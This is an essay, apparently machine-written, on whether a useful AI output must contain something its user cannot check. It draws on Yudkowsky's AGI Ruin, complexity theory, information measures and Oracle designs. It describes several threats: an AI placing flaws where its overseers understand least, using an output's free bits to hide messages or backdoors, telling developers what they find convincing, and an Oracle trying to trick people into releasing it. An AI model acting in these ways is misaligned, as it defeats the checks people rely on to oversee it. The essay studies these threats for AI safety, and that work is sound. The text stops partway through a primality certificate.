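# Whether Valuable AI Outputs Must Contain Content Their Users Cannot Check

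## The argument that a useful output is one its user cannot check

People increasingly rely on work done by AI systems, such as mathematical proofs, computer programs, summaries of long files, and plans. An *output* is whatever the AI produces for use. Before relying on an output, a careful user runs a *check*, a procedure that the user has the time and resources to carry out and that accepts or rejects the output with respect to a stated property. For example, a clerk runs a check by adding up a column of figures to confirm the total.

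According to one argument in AI safety, users cannot check the part of an AI's output that makes it useful. An output is useful because it contains something the user did not know, and a user who did not know it cannot confirm it, so they have to take it on trust. If this is right, nobody can make a powerful and possibly hostile AI safe by inspecting its work before acting on it. But if users can check some kinds of useful output, they can get those even from an AI they do not trust at all.

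### Yudkowsky's version

The best-known statement of this argument is in Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *AGI Ruin* (2022), a numbered list of reasons to expect disaster from artificial general intelligence (AGI). Yudkowsky has argued since the 2000s that advanced AI could kill everyone. MIRI, the research institute he co-founded, publishes a revised text of the essay. Items 28 to 30 deal with inspecting outputs.

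According to item 28, an AI that is smarter than people in some domain examines options they would never consider, and they cannot go through all those options in their heads or foresee everything its outputs will lead to. According to item 29, an output has its real effects only after passing through the world, a huge environment that people only partly understand, so they cannot tell from reading the output whether its effects will be good.

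In item 30, Yudkowsky draws this conclusion for what he calls a pivotal act, a single large task that stops everyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. (His usual example is burning all the GPUs, the chips that AI runs on, which he uses to show how much power is required but does not recommend.) If people could already do this, they would not be waiting for an AI. So the AI has to contribute knowledge they lack, at least that a certain sequence of actions leads to the world they want. People without that knowledge cannot work out all the consequences of those actions from what they do know. He concludes that no output that could save the world is "humanly checkable". He adds that nobody could guarantee seeing through every plan of an ill-disposed human of their own intelligence who was trying to fool them, so an AI whose plans people can see through completely must be weaker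 than that human.

This conclusion covers only outputs powerful enough for a pivotal act. Without the restriction, the reasoning becomes a general argument:

1. An output helps its user only if it tells the user something new.
2. What is new to the user, the user could not have produced.
3. What the user could not have produced, the user cannot confirm.
4. So the user takes the useful part of the output on trust.

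The first two premises need a charitable reading. People often pay for work they could have done themselves, so "could not have produced" has to mean "could not have produced with the time and money at hand". Read that way, the premises are close enough to true. The argument then depends on premise 3, which moves from "did not know beforehand" to "cannot confirm afterwards". But the user's position has changed by then, because the user now has the output.

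### Where the step fails and where it looks strong

The mathematician Carl Pomerance (1996), in *A Tale of Two Sieves*, recalls a school contest from around 1960 that gave entrants five minutes to factor 8,051 without a calculator. He knew that trying every possible divisor up to the square root, about 90, would work, but he spent a couple of minutes looking for a cleverer method and started dividing too late to solve the problem. The cleverer method was to notice that 8,051 is 8,100 − 49, or 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7), or 83 × 97.

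Now suppose that someone gives the contestant the two factors, 83 and 97. A hundred 83s make 8,300, three 83s make 249, and 8,300 − 249 is 8,051. This check takes a few seconds, whereas finding 83 by trying the primes in order takes 23 divisions. The contestant did not know the answer and could not have found it in time, but can still confirm it. The check does not depend on the honesty of whoever supplied the factors, or on knowing the trick with the squares. Pomerance observes that when a factoring method ends with the claim that one number divides another, anyone can easily test the claim, so mathematicians can get by without a theorem that the method always works.

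The gap between finding factors and confirming them also widens as the numbers grow. In 1977 Martin Gardner's column in *Scientific American* included an estimate that factoring a certain 129-digit number would take 40 quadrillion years. Researchers had factored it by 1994 using Pomerance's algorithm, the quadratic sieve, and confirming the result takes one multiplication.

A plan whose effects unfold over years is much harder to check. Suppose an AI proposes a twenty-year programme for a river basin: where to put dams, which wetlands to restore, how to price water. The user can confirm that the costs add up and that each dam meets the building code. But the user wants to know whether the basin and its people will be better off at the end, and no analysis of the plan's text can settle that, because it depends on soils, markets and politics. The user can consult their own understanding of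 those things, but the plan was worth having because the AI understood them better. The user can also carry out the plan and see, but by then a bad plan will have done its damage. The problem is worse because, as Yudkowsky points out in item 31, an AI that understands its own situation can choose outputs to deceive, which here means putting the flaws where the user's understanding is weakest.

The standard example of premise 3 in its strongest form is an air conditioner. Yudkowsky writes in item 36 that someone in the thirteenth century who was shown a correct design would not see why the air comes out cold, because the design uses laws of physics they have never heard of. An entry on the forum LessWrong, *strong uncontainability*, defines the general case: an agent is strongly uncontainable in a domain if it has strategies that you would not expect to work even after hearing exactly what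 they are, unless someone also told you further background facts. According to the entry, whether a clever agent has such strategies depends on the domain. Nobody has one at tic-tac-toe, and chemistry is well enough understood to rule out turning lead into gold with ordinary reagents, however smart the chemist. Such strategies are likelier in human psychology, which is complicated and has often surprised people.

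The air conditioner example supports the argument less than it seems to, however. In the version given in Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, an encyclopedia entry on AI alignment, the medieval observer sees only a sketch, and nobody runs the machine or explains it. If the observer could switch it on, they would feel the cold air within a minute and know that it works. The river plan allows no such quick test. So when an unfamiliar idea can't be confirmed, it is largely because trying it out is slow, expensive or irreversible. Premise 3 is weak wherever a quick, cheap and harmless trial exists, even if the idea is completely unfamiliar to the user.

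### Three things "check" can mean

Much of the disagreement comes from using "check" in three senses. Checking an output can mean confirming that it has a stated property, such as that two numbers multiply to 8,051. It can also mean foreseeing all the consequences of using the output, or understanding why it works.

A person can check something, understand how it works, or foresee its effects without doing the other two. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, describe a conference organizer who wants to know whether a schedule written by a language model has conflicts. The organizer can compare its entries with the fixed records of speakers and rooms without knowing how the model produced it. Zhang and colleagues call this "verifiability without transparency". The organizer may still not foresee that a schedule without conflicts puts the two most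 popular talks at the same hour. The engineers who introduced chlorofluorocarbon refrigerants understood well why the chemicals cooled, but did not foresee what they would do to the ozone layer.

Predicting an output is also different from checking it. Arbital gives the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997. Anyone who could predict each of its moves could play at least as well as it did, but a spectator who could never have predicted the winning move can still confirm that the final position is checkmate. The part of item 28 about options that people would never think of concerns prediction, which happens before there is an output to check, so it gives premise 3 little support.

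Yudkowsky's claim is about foresight. Item 29 is about whether people can tell from an output that its consequences will be good, and item 30 is about working out all the results of a sequence of actions. Most of the replies are about confirming a stated property. In *On AGI Ruin*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz answered item 28 with an example from mathematics. He wrote that an AI might be vastly better at it than Terence Tao, one of the best living mathematicians, and Tao could still read its proofs and spot any invalid steps. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that in research generally, checking work is easier than doing it. A reader can confirm that each step of a proof follows without any view about how the theorem will affect the world.

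Mowshowitz also addresses foresight. He points out that once someone proposes a course of action, people can often see what it would do and whether it is a good idea, even if they would never have come up with it themselves. That is true of a lot of advice, and it counts against the general argument. He does not think it holds for the large cases, such as nanotechnology, where it seems to him that people could not see the consequences. He reads item 30 as claiming only that no combination of checkable outputs is enough for a pivotal act. He is not convinced that this is true, but he does not name a combination that would be enough.

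*DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* shows the same split. Eight alignment researchers at Google's AI laboratory rated Yudkowsky's items, and item 28 was among those they agreed with most, while item 30 was among the most controversial. One researcher rejected item 30 because verification is easier than generation, and another because of the idea of a pivotal act. Some of the eight worked from one-line summaries. The summary of item 30 says that no humanly checkable output is powerful enough to save the world, but omits the part about foreseeing all the results. Someone answering the summary could reasonably take "checkable" to mean that a property can be confirmed, so the disagreement may be smaller than the ratings suggest. One researcher mostly agreed with item 29 but thought people might evaluate the reasoning behind an output when they cannot evaluate its consequences.

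Yudkowsky and Nate Soares later made a claim that does not depend on pivotal acts. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that if an AI proposed solutions to the AI alignment problem, people could not tell the right ones from the wrong ones, or the honest ones from traps. As evidence, they say that researchers in the field have failed to sort good plans from bad even when humans wrote all the plans, nobody was trying to fool them, and they had years to think. This is an empirical claim about one kind of output, and it is more modest than premise 3.

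### Provers and verifiers

Complexity theory, a branch of computer science, has an exact theory of confirming stated properties. A *prover*, which may be untrustworthy, makes a claim, and a weaker *verifier* tests it. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the theory to test AI agents. It gives the usual definitions, in which the prover has unlimited computing power, while the verifier may make random choices but must finish in polynomial time.

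A procedure runs in *polynomial time* if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input, such as the square or the cube. Multiplying two *n*-digit numbers by the school method takes about *n*² small multiplications, so doubling the digits quadruples the work. Factoring a number by trying every divisor up to its square root takes ten times as much work for every two extra digits. For Gardner's 129-digit number, confirming the factors takes some 4,000 small multiplications, while finding them by brute force takes up to about 10⁶⁴ divisions. Theorists use polynomial time as a loose standard for what is practical to compute, since it also includes procedures that take *n*⁵⁰ steps.

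In the theory, a verifier must meet two conditions. When a claim is true, some prover must be able to get it accepted with high probability, which is called completeness. When a claim is false, no prover may be able to get it accepted with more than a small probability. The *soundness error* is the highest probability with which any prover can get a false claim accepted. Checking two proposed factors by multiplying them has a soundness error of zero. Shu and colleagues allow a soundness error of at most 2⁻²³ in their tests, about one in eight million.

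Repeating a randomized check can quickly reduce the chance of accepting a false claim. If a false claim passes one check at most half the time, it passes twenty independent checks at most about once in a million. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) uses this standard technique and notes that the verifier's work grows only in proportion to the number of repetitions, while the error halves with each one. Repetition helps much less when a single check is unlikely to catch the error. Suppose the conference schedule has to meet 200 requirements and breaks just one. An organizer who checks one requirement at random misses the conflict 199 times out of 200, and after twenty such checks still misses it about nine times in ten.

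A check's soundness error also has to be low enough for the check to withstand repeated attempts. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that developers could keep asking an AI for new ideas until the ideas are too complicated for anyone to find the flaw. If each bad proposal independently has a 1% chance of getting through, the probability that at least one of a hundred gets through is about 63%. A check with an error of one in eight million can withstand that many attempts, but a human reader whose error nobody has measured may not.

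The classical theory assumes that the verifier carries out every step correctly, but human verifiers make mistakes. Zhang and colleagues drop that assumption and find that each extra check guards against false claims but also gives a true claim another chance to be wrongly rejected. If a person carries out each check correctly 95% of the time, independently, and any slip leads to rejection, a true claim passes twenty checks in a row only about 36% of the time.

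The theory also requires a claim that is definitely true or false, and Zhang and colleagues restrict their model to such claims. Examples are "these two numbers multiply to 8,051" and "this schedule has no conflicts". "This plan for the river will turn out well" doesn't qualify until someone defines what turning out well means, and even then the user needs a way to test the claim before any dams are built.

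## Working out what information an output adds and which part goes unchecked

The argument's first premise is that an output helps only by telling its user something new. Several exact measures of how much is new in a message give different results, even when the message is just the two factors of 8,051. Under some of them, the first premise is false. Under others it is true, but the third premise, that users cannot confirm what they could not have produced, does not follow from it.

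### Surprise and the scandal of deduction

The oldest measure, which Claude Shannon published in 1948, is based on how surprising a message is. If the user assigns probability *P* to a message before reading it, the message carries log₂(1/*P*) *bits*. One bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A random letter carries log₂ 26, or about 4.7, bits. Quanta Magazine gives the same figure for the average number of yes-or-no questions a good guesser needs to find the letter.

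If Pomerance's contestant thought each of the 24 primes below 90 was equally likely to be the smaller factor of 8,051, the answer "83" gives the contestant log₂ 24, or about 4.6, bits of information. One multiplication is enough to check all of that information.

But the contestant also knows the rules of arithmetic, which imply that 83 divides 8,051. A perfect reasoner would have given that fact probability 1 from the start, so by this measure the factors give the contestant log₂(1/1) = 0 bits of information. D'Agostino and Floridi (2008), in *The enduring scandal of deduction*, explain why the same is true of every valid inference. A conclusion follows from some premises exactly when "if the premises, then the conclusion" is a tautology, a sentence true in every possible situation. Tautologies have probability 1 and carry no information, so no deduction can add any. The philosopher Jaakko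 Hintikka called this the "scandal of deduction" in 1973, and asked "in what other sense, then, does deductive reasoning give us new information?" Michael Dummett pointed out that if the standard account were right, anyone who accepted the axioms of a mathematical theory would thereby know all its theorems, which is nonsense.

The philosophers Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel stated the puzzle as a dilemma. An inference is invalid if its conclusion is not contained in the premises and useless if it is, so no inference can be both valid and useful. The argument about AI outputs is very close to this one, with "checkable" in place of "valid". But mathematics is full of inferences that are both valid and useful. The mistake is to assume that people who know the premises also know everything the premises contain.

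Hintikka, in *Complexity of information extraction in logical semantics*, tries to repair the measure. Some possibilities that a sentence seems to leave open are only apparent, and ruling them out takes logical inference. *Surface information* counts those possibilities as open and *depth information* does not, so deduction can increase only surface information. On Hintikka's account, reasoning with just "and", "or", "not" and "if" still adds nothing, because a mechanical method, the truth table, settles every question about it. D'Agostino and Floridi reject this because the method is far too slow. A truth table needs a row for each combination of true and false, or about 10³⁰ rows for 100 basic statements. They instead grade inferences by how far the reasoner has to suppose things that the premises do not contain. For example, a reader gets from "A or B", "if A then C" and "if B then C"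 to C by supposing first that A is true and then that it is false, and finding that C follows both times. Every grade has a polynomial-time procedure, but higher grades take more computation.

In *Two Puzzles About Computation*, the computer scientist Samson Abramsky (2014) raises the same puzzle about computers, asking why we run a program when the program and its input already imply the output. He recalls that an eminent physicist once demanded to know how computing could increase information when Shannon's theory rules it out, and that he had no very convincing reply. His later answer is that computing makes implicit knowledge explicit. For example, someone who has the expression "83 × 97" can calculate the number it describes, and doing so gives them the number written out as "8,051". He also reports a colleague's remark that going from 15 to 3 × 5 can be as informative as going from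 3 × 5 to 15, depending on what the user wants.

Even recent extensions of Shannon's theory leave out the effort of reasoning. *New fundamental limits incorporating logical reasoning into Shannon's information theory* (Lastras, Lenchner and colleagues, 2026) studies a sender who helps a receiver prove a sentence, and works out the smallest number of bits the sender must transmit. It counts only the bits exchanged, however long the receiver then has to reason. So a theorem the receiver could derive alone requires no bits to communicate, even if deriving it would take a century.

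### The shortest program that prints the output

In the 1960s Andrei Kolmogorov proposed a measure of information that, unlike Shannon's, does not need probabilities. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string of symbols *x*, written K(*x*), is the length of the shortest program that prints *x* and then stops. K(*x* | *y*) is the length of the shortest program that does so when given *y* as input. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues give these definitions in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) and note that switching to another programming language changes K(*x*) by at most a constant that does not depend on *x*. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, while the results of a million coin tosses almost always have a complexity of about a million bits, because there are far too few short programs to print all the possible sequences.

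Now suppose that the user has a problem and a program that checks proposed solutions, always finishing with "accept" or "reject". If an acceptable output exists, another program can find one as follows:

1. Go through all possible outputs, shortest first, and in alphabetical order within each length.
2. Run the check on each of them.
3. Print the first output that passes, and stop.

These instructions are equally long whether the problem is to factor a number or to design a bridge, and whether the solution has ten symbols or ten million. So for the first output that passes,

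K(output | problem, check) ≤ *c*,

where *c* is a constant. By Kolmogorov's measure, a user who has the problem and the check is missing almost no data. What the user lacks is computing time, and usually a hopeless amount of it. A 1,000-bit output has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates, about 10³⁰¹, and no computer could try them all. An AI that finds a solution some faster way has done something very valuable, and yet the first premise, taken in Kolmogorov's sense, is false.

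Finzi and colleagues think such cases count against the measure. A deterministic program *f* can add hardly any complexity to its input, since K(*f*(*x*)) ≤ K(*x*) + K(*f*) + *c*. Their main example is AlphaZero, which learned chess from the rules and a short learning algorithm, without any human games. It became superhuman, and what it learned fills megabytes. By Kolmogorov's measure it learned almost nothing, because a short program (the rules plus the learning algorithm) can reproduce everything it learned.

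Another limit of the search program is that it works with any check that eventually finishes, including one that would take too long for any user to run. For example, a computer could work out who wins at chess under perfect play by going through every possible game, so the answer has a tiny Kolmogorov complexity. But a user who is told only "White can force a win" has no practical way to confirm it from that statement. A user may therefore be unable to check an answer even when computing time is all they lack.

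### Measures for users with limited time

According to *Relativity of Depth and Sophistication* (2020), Kolmogorov's founding paper ends by proposing to study how "the necessary complexity of a program" relates to its "permissible difficulty". The simplest way to do so is to limit the program's running time. *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2020) defines Kᵗ(*x*) as the length of the shortest program that prints *x* within *t* steps, where *t* may depend on the length of *x*. Kᵗ(*x*) is never much more than the length of *x*, because a program can always contain *x* and copy it out. *Depth as Randomness Deficiency* (2008) describes the difference Kᵗ(*x*) − K(*x*), known as *computational depth*. It is the number of extra bits that a user limited to *t* steps must be given but a user with unlimited time could work out.

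Leonid Levin's measure, Kt, sets no time limit but counts running time as part of the total. It adds the length of a program in bits to the base-2 logarithm of its running time, and takes the smallest total over all programs that print *x*. Brute force on Gardner's 129-digit number takes up to about 10⁶⁴ divisions, which adds some 213 bits, about as many as it takes to write out the smaller factor. By this measure, blind search is therefore no better than being told the answer. A faster method such as Pomerance's lowers the total by one bit each time it halves the running time. Levin's measure is itself probably hard to calculate. As of *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (2022), researchers believed that no polynomial-time procedure could calculate it, but had proved this only for a randomized version of the measure.

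Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, adapt Shannon's measure in the same spirit. They start with a family *V* of prediction methods that a particular user is able to apply. The user's uncertainty about *Y* is the average surprise that remains under the best method in *V*, and the *V-information* that *X* gives about *Y* is the amount by which seeing *X* reduces this uncertainty:

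I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

If *V* contains every possible method, V-information is the same as Shannon's ordinary measure. If *V* contains only methods people can use in practice, an eavesdropper learns almost nothing about the enemy's plans from an encrypted message but may learn a lot from the decrypted one. Decryption adds V-information but no Shannon information, because an eavesdropper with unlimited computing could have broken the code. An AI that solves a hard problem helps its user in the same way.

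Finzi and colleagues propose a measure called epiplexity, which separates what a limited observer can learn from what looks like noise to that observer. Among programs that run within a time limit, they choose the one with the smallest total of program length and average surprise left in the data. The program's length is the *epiplexity* and the leftover surprise is the *time-bounded entropy*. To test the idea, they trained language models to predict how rows of 64 black or white cells would look after 48 applications of a simple rule. Under one rule, the pattern repeated and the models soon had nothing left to learn. Under another, the models made no progress, so the data were pure noise to them. Under a third, the models kept improving as they got more computing power, and the measured epiplexity was high. The three rules are about equally short to write down, so Kolmogorov's measure would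 hardly distinguish between them.

A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a long stream that looks random. Finzi and colleagues prove that nearly every bit of the stream is new to an observer limited to polynomial time. Given the seed, though, the same observer can run the generator and check the whole stream, so an output can be almost entirely new to its user and still be fully checkable.

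With measures like these, the first premise is true, because a useful output gives a limited user something they lacked. The second is also true, but the third still does not follow, and factoring is not the only counterexample. Xu and colleagues point out that modern cryptography relies on functions that are quick to compute and, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse. If an AI reverses one, its user can confirm the result by computing the function forwards.

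### Counting checked bits and free bits

A successful check may leave part of the output undetermined. Suppose *N* outputs are possible and *M* of them would pass. The check then fixes log₂(*N*/*M*) bits of the output. The other log₂ *M* bits, called *free bits*, specify which of the *M* passing outputs it is.

There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible outputs of 1,000 bits. If 2⁴⁰ of them, about a trillion, are acceptable, the check fixes 960 bits and leaves 40 free. The free bits are usually spread over the whole output rather than confined to 40 particular positions, as in a program whose author can choose the variable names and the order of the functions. A problem with just one solution leaves log₂ 1 = 0 bits free. Factoring 8,051 leaves one bit free if the factors may be listed in either order, and none if the smaller has to come first. In the conference schedule, if ten of the talks could go in any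 order without causing a conflict, there are 10! = 3,628,800 acceptable orders, or about 22 free bits.

The count also shows how much data an output can contain that the user could not have computed. With unlimited time, the user could list all the acceptable outputs and would then need to know only which one the AI picked. Identifying one item in a list of 2⁴⁰ takes 40 bits. The rest of the 1,000-bit output follows from the problem and the check. Bennett makes a similar point about genomes in *Complexity in the Universe*. The information in a genome, in Kolmogorov's sense, reflects how much of the genome is left undetermined by the need to survive. Much of that information records what he calls "frozen accidents", evolutionary outcomes that could just as easily have been different.

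These figures assume that the check rejects every bad output. Suppose instead that it always accepts the same one in a million bad outputs. Of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible outputs it then accepts about 2⁹⁸⁰, so it fixes only 20 bits instead of 960. This hardly matters if the author makes mistakes at random, since the check will almost always catch a random mistake. But a hostile author who knows which bad outputs the check accepts can submit one of them. A check that makes fresh random choices each time is safer in this respect, because the author cannot know in advance which bad outputs it will accept.

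Free bits matter even when the check is perfect, because a hostile author can choose whichever passing output suits it, and might use that choice to hide a message for someone else or to build in a backdoor that the check cannot detect. The number of free bits is a poor guide to the harm they could do. As Lastras and colleagues observe, a single bit from a reliable sensor may signal when a car should stop, while a bit from a faulty sensor is useless. If two dam sites meet the building code but only one sits on sound rock, a check that covers only the code leaves one free bit, the choice of site, and the dam's safety depends on it. The user can remove that free bit by adding sound rock to the specification, the exact statement of the property that the check tests, provided that someone has thought of it.

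### Facts about the world

In the examples so far, the user could have worked out everything except the free bits with enough computing time. But an AI can also supply facts that the user lacks the data to work out. If an AI with access to camera footage tells someone which of 1,024 equally likely places their lost key is in, it gives them ten bits they could not have got by thinking. They can still confirm the answer in a few seconds by looking there, so the third premise fails even though the user lacked data as well as time.

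The argument works better for a forecast. Suppose the AI predicts the rainfall in the river basin twenty years from now, and the engineers have to decide this year how high to build a dam. Like the position of the key, future rainfall is a fact about the world that the user doesn't have. The engineers can confirm the forecast by waiting, but only long after they have built the dam.

People may never be able to check some facts, which Christiano calls *inaccessible information*. Under his informal definition, people can access a fact by checking it directly, using other facts they can access, or through *transfer*. In transfer, people train a model on things they can check, and the simplest model that gets those right may also answer a further question correctly. Any fact that people can't access in either way is inaccessible. For example, what Alice will say next is accessible, but what she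 is thinking may not be. Similarly, a person can check the figures on their financial statement more easily than how much money they really have. Christiano treats access as a matter of degree and is unsure whether long-range predictions are accessible by transfer.

Transfer is a weaker route than direct checking, because a model may give the right answer without the user having any way to tell that it is right. This gap is Christiano's main worry. Suppose a model predicts Alice's behaviour very well, and so contains a good deal of information about her state of mind. Its developers train it to answer "Is Alice happy?", rewarding answers that are plausible and consistent with everything they can check. The model can earn the reward by reporting what its own picture of Alice implies, or by working out which answer the developers will find most convincing. Both methods can pass every test the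 developers have, and the second may be simpler to learn. In terms of the counting above, the answer to the question is a bit that the tests leave free.

Christiano also argues that ignoring such facts would do people serious harm. A company run entirely on quick tests of things it could easily measure would let its code decay and use up its customers' goodwill. If some AI systems can plan with facts that people cannot access, people who rely on accessible facts will lose out to those systems. He offers this as an informal argument with possible loopholes, and suggests several ways around the problem, such as requiring the outputs of separate models to form a consistent story. The argument does not show that a given fact must stay inaccessible forever, since a new instrument can make hidden damage in a machine visible to anyone.

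### Limiting how much an answer can carry

A user who cannot confirm an answer can still limit the damage it might do. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) consider an Oracle, an AI that can affect the world only by answering questions. They assume that it is arbitrarily intelligent, that it has the goal of escaping, and that at least one possible message would persuade or trick people into releasing it. Their *low-bandwidth Oracle* may only choose its answer from a list that its users drew up beforehand and believe to be safe. In the extreme case, the list is "yes" and "no". For more general answers, users can estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones.

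Choosing from a list of 1,024 answers limits the AI's output to ten bits, whether or not anyone can check the answers. In one example with such a list, the users trust only messages of up to five bits, so they might ask one AI for the first half of the answer and another for the second. This is safe if they can verify and reward the first half before they ask for the second. If they can judge the halves only together, each AI can supply part of a dangerous message. A single AI that optimizes for its rewards over many questions could do the same alone, so the design requires it to optimize only for the reward for its next answer.

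That reward usually depends on what happens later. If the list contains companies, the AI might score 1 for naming the one whose shares do best over the following week and 0 for the one whose shares do worst. A research funder could fund the project the AI recommends and another picked at random, then reward the AI according to how much better its choice turns out. In both cases, the feedback gives the AI a reason to answer well, but it comes after the user has acted on the answer, so the user can't use it to check that answer beforehand.

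A second design in the same paper, the *counterfactual Oracle*, uses that kind of feedback to make forecasts more trustworthy. At random times, an automatic system hides the AI's answer from everyone, waits for the outcome, and rewards the AI for accuracy. Otherwise the AI gets no reward, and its run ends before anyone reads the answer, so manipulating its readers can't benefit it. However, this means the AI predicts what would happen if nobody read its prediction. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network this way to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. In their set-up, publishing a prediction changed the result, so a company on course for a profit of 6 made 7.8 once the AI had publicly predicted 6. The network's error fell to zero for the hidden answers but not for the published ones. For a twenty-year forecast, the automatic system would also have to wait twenty years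 for each score.

Restricting the list works best when the users have already examined every option on it. If engineers draw up eight acceptable plans for the river, they can let an untrusted AI choose among them. The choice carries three bits, and the engineers cannot check any of those bits, but the worst possible result is the least good of eight acceptable plans. However, the AI cannot propose a plan the engineers hadn't thought of, and Yudkowsky's argument is about plans that people could not have put on the list.

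The argument therefore holds when an output adds a fact about the world that the user cannot observe before having to act on it, or free bits that matter to the user. It fails when the output adds the result of a computation that the user can easily confirm, even if finding that result took a lot of work.

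## Looking for a short certificate

A user deciding whether to rely on an output should first look for a *certificate*, extra text that lets a verifier confirm a claim quickly without trusting whoever wrote it. Some outputs, such as the factors of 8,051, are their own certificates. For others, the AI has to supply one. The mathematical consultant John D. Cook collects examples in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*. A student can confirm a solution to a differential equation by substituting it into the equation, even if the solution was a guess. For some planning problems, a powerful computer can find the best plan and a phone can then confirm that it is the best.

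### Claims with short certificates

A yes-or-no question about an input *x* is in the class *NP* if it has a polynomial-time verifier for which the following holds:

The answer is yes exactly when the verifier accepts some certificate of polynomial length.

Both limits are relative to the length of *x*. If the answer is no, the verifier rejects every text, so the soundness error is zero, even against a prover with unlimited computing power. The class *P* contains the questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time without a certificate. Every question in P is also in NP, since a verifier can ignore the certificate and work out the answer. The *P versus NP* problem is whether the two classes are the same, that is, whether every answer that is quick to confirm is also quick to find.

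A standard example of a question in NP is *3-SAT*. The input is a list of clauses, each of which joins three variables or their negations with "or". The question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. Suppose a conference has three talks, *x*, *y* and *z*, and "true" means that a talk is in the morning. The speakers' demands amount to the seven clauses below. A prover says that a timetable can meet them all, and offers as a certificate "*x* true, *y* false, *z* true". The verifier only has to find one true part in each clause:

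| Clause | Why it holds |
|---|---|
| *x* or *y* or *z* | *x* is true |
| *x* or *y* or not *z* | *x* is true |
| *x* or not *y* or *z* | *x* is true |
| *x* or not *y* or not *z* | *x* is true |
| not *x* or *y* or *z* | *z* is true |
| not *x* or not *y* or *z* | *y* is false |
| not *x* or not *y* or not *z* | *y* is false |

Without the certificate, the verifier would have to search through the possible timetables. Each clause rules out exactly one of the eight (the first rules out having all three talks in the afternoon), so only this one is left. Eight timetables are easy to go through, but every extra variable doubles the number of possibilities. With 300 variables there are 2³⁰⁰ assignments, about 2 × 10⁹⁰, whereas checking a proposed assignment against 1,200 clauses takes at most 3,600 lookups.

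3-SAT is also *NP-complete*, which means a computer can translate any question in NP into a 3-SAT formula in polynomial time. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) explains that a polynomial-time method for 3-SAT would therefore give one for every question in NP.

A prover who offers no certificate has not shown whether the claim is true or false. The claim may be false, the prover may have failed to find a certificate, or a hostile prover may be withholding one.

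### Factoring a 270-digit number

A factoring record from September 2026 shows how much harder it can be to find an answer than to confirm it. RSA-896 is a 270-digit (896-bit) number that RSA Laboratories published as a challenge. RSA encryption is secure only if factoring such numbers is hard. Stephen Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, factored RSA-896 with the help of the company's AI model, Claude. According to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026), Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to run on GPUs, and the computation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, equivalent to about 1,100 GPUs running continuously.

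*RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) prints the number and its two 135-digit factors. Multiplying the factors by the school method takes 135², or about 18,000, single-digit multiplications. Anyone can check the last three digits by hand: the factors end in 919 and 489, 919 × 489 = 449,391, and RSA-896 ends in 391. Many wrong pairs would also pass that test, but only a correct pair passes the full multiplication.

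Thirty GPU-years is nearly a billion seconds. Even if the multiplication took a whole second, far longer than a modern computer needs, finding the factors took about a billion times as long as confirming them. As with 8,051, the check doesn't depend on the reliability of whoever or whatever found the factors, including the software that Claude adapted.

### Showing that no flaw exists

Now suppose another speaker's demand adds an eighth clause to the timetable problem, "not *x* or *y* or not *z*". It rules out the only timetable that was left, so the problem has no solution. The prover can show this by listing all eight timetables, each with a clause it breaks. But for 300 variables the list would have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ lines.

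"Is this formula impossible to satisfy?" is a question in *co-NP*, the class of questions whose "no" answers have short certificates. An assignment that satisfies the formula proves that the answer is no. No known kind of short certificate proves every "yes".

Claims that an AI's work has no flaws are often like this. Suppose an AI writes a program that always finishes quickly, and the user wants to know whether any 1,000-bit input makes it crash. If one does, that input is a certificate, since the user can run the program on it and watch it crash. If none does, the user would have to try all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ inputs or find another way to show this. The user can safely use an untrusted AI to look for bugs, because each bug it reports is easy to confirm. But if the AI reports no bugs, the user cannot tell whether there are none or the AI missed or concealed some. A formal proof that the program never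 crashes would answer the question, and software could check it, but a short proof may not exist.

Some claims that no better answer exists have short certificates. Suppose a workshop earns $3 on each table and $2 on each chair. A table takes one hour of carpentry and two of painting, a chair takes one hour of each, and the workshop has 10 hours of carpentry and 15 of painting available. An AI recommends making five tables and five chairs, which earns $25, and claims that no plan earns more. The certificate is the instruction "add the two limits together". For *t* tables and *c* chairs, carpentry takes *t* + *c* hours and painting takes 2*t* + *c*, so the total, 3*t* + 2*c*, is at most 25. The profit in dollars is also 3*t* + 2*c*, so it is at most 25 too. Problems of this type are called linear programs, and whenever one has a best solution, adding suitable multiples of its constraints proves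 that no solution is better.

Prime numbers are another exception. "83 is prime" means that no smaller number except 1 divides 83, yet it has a short certificate of the kind that Cook calls a Pratt certificate. It uses the remainders that powers of 2 leave when divided by 83:

1. 2⁸² leaves the remainder 1, so the remainders repeat after 82 steps.
2. 2⁴¹ leaves 82 and 2² leaves 4. Since 82 = 2 × 41 and both of those factors are prime, this is enough to show that the remainders do not repeat any sooner.
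3. The 82 remainders are therefore all different, and must be the numbers from 1 to 82 in some order.
4. The number 2 shares no factor with 83, so neither do its powers or their remainders. None of the numbers from 2 to 82 can then divide 83.

The full certificate also includes a similar proof that 41 is prime.

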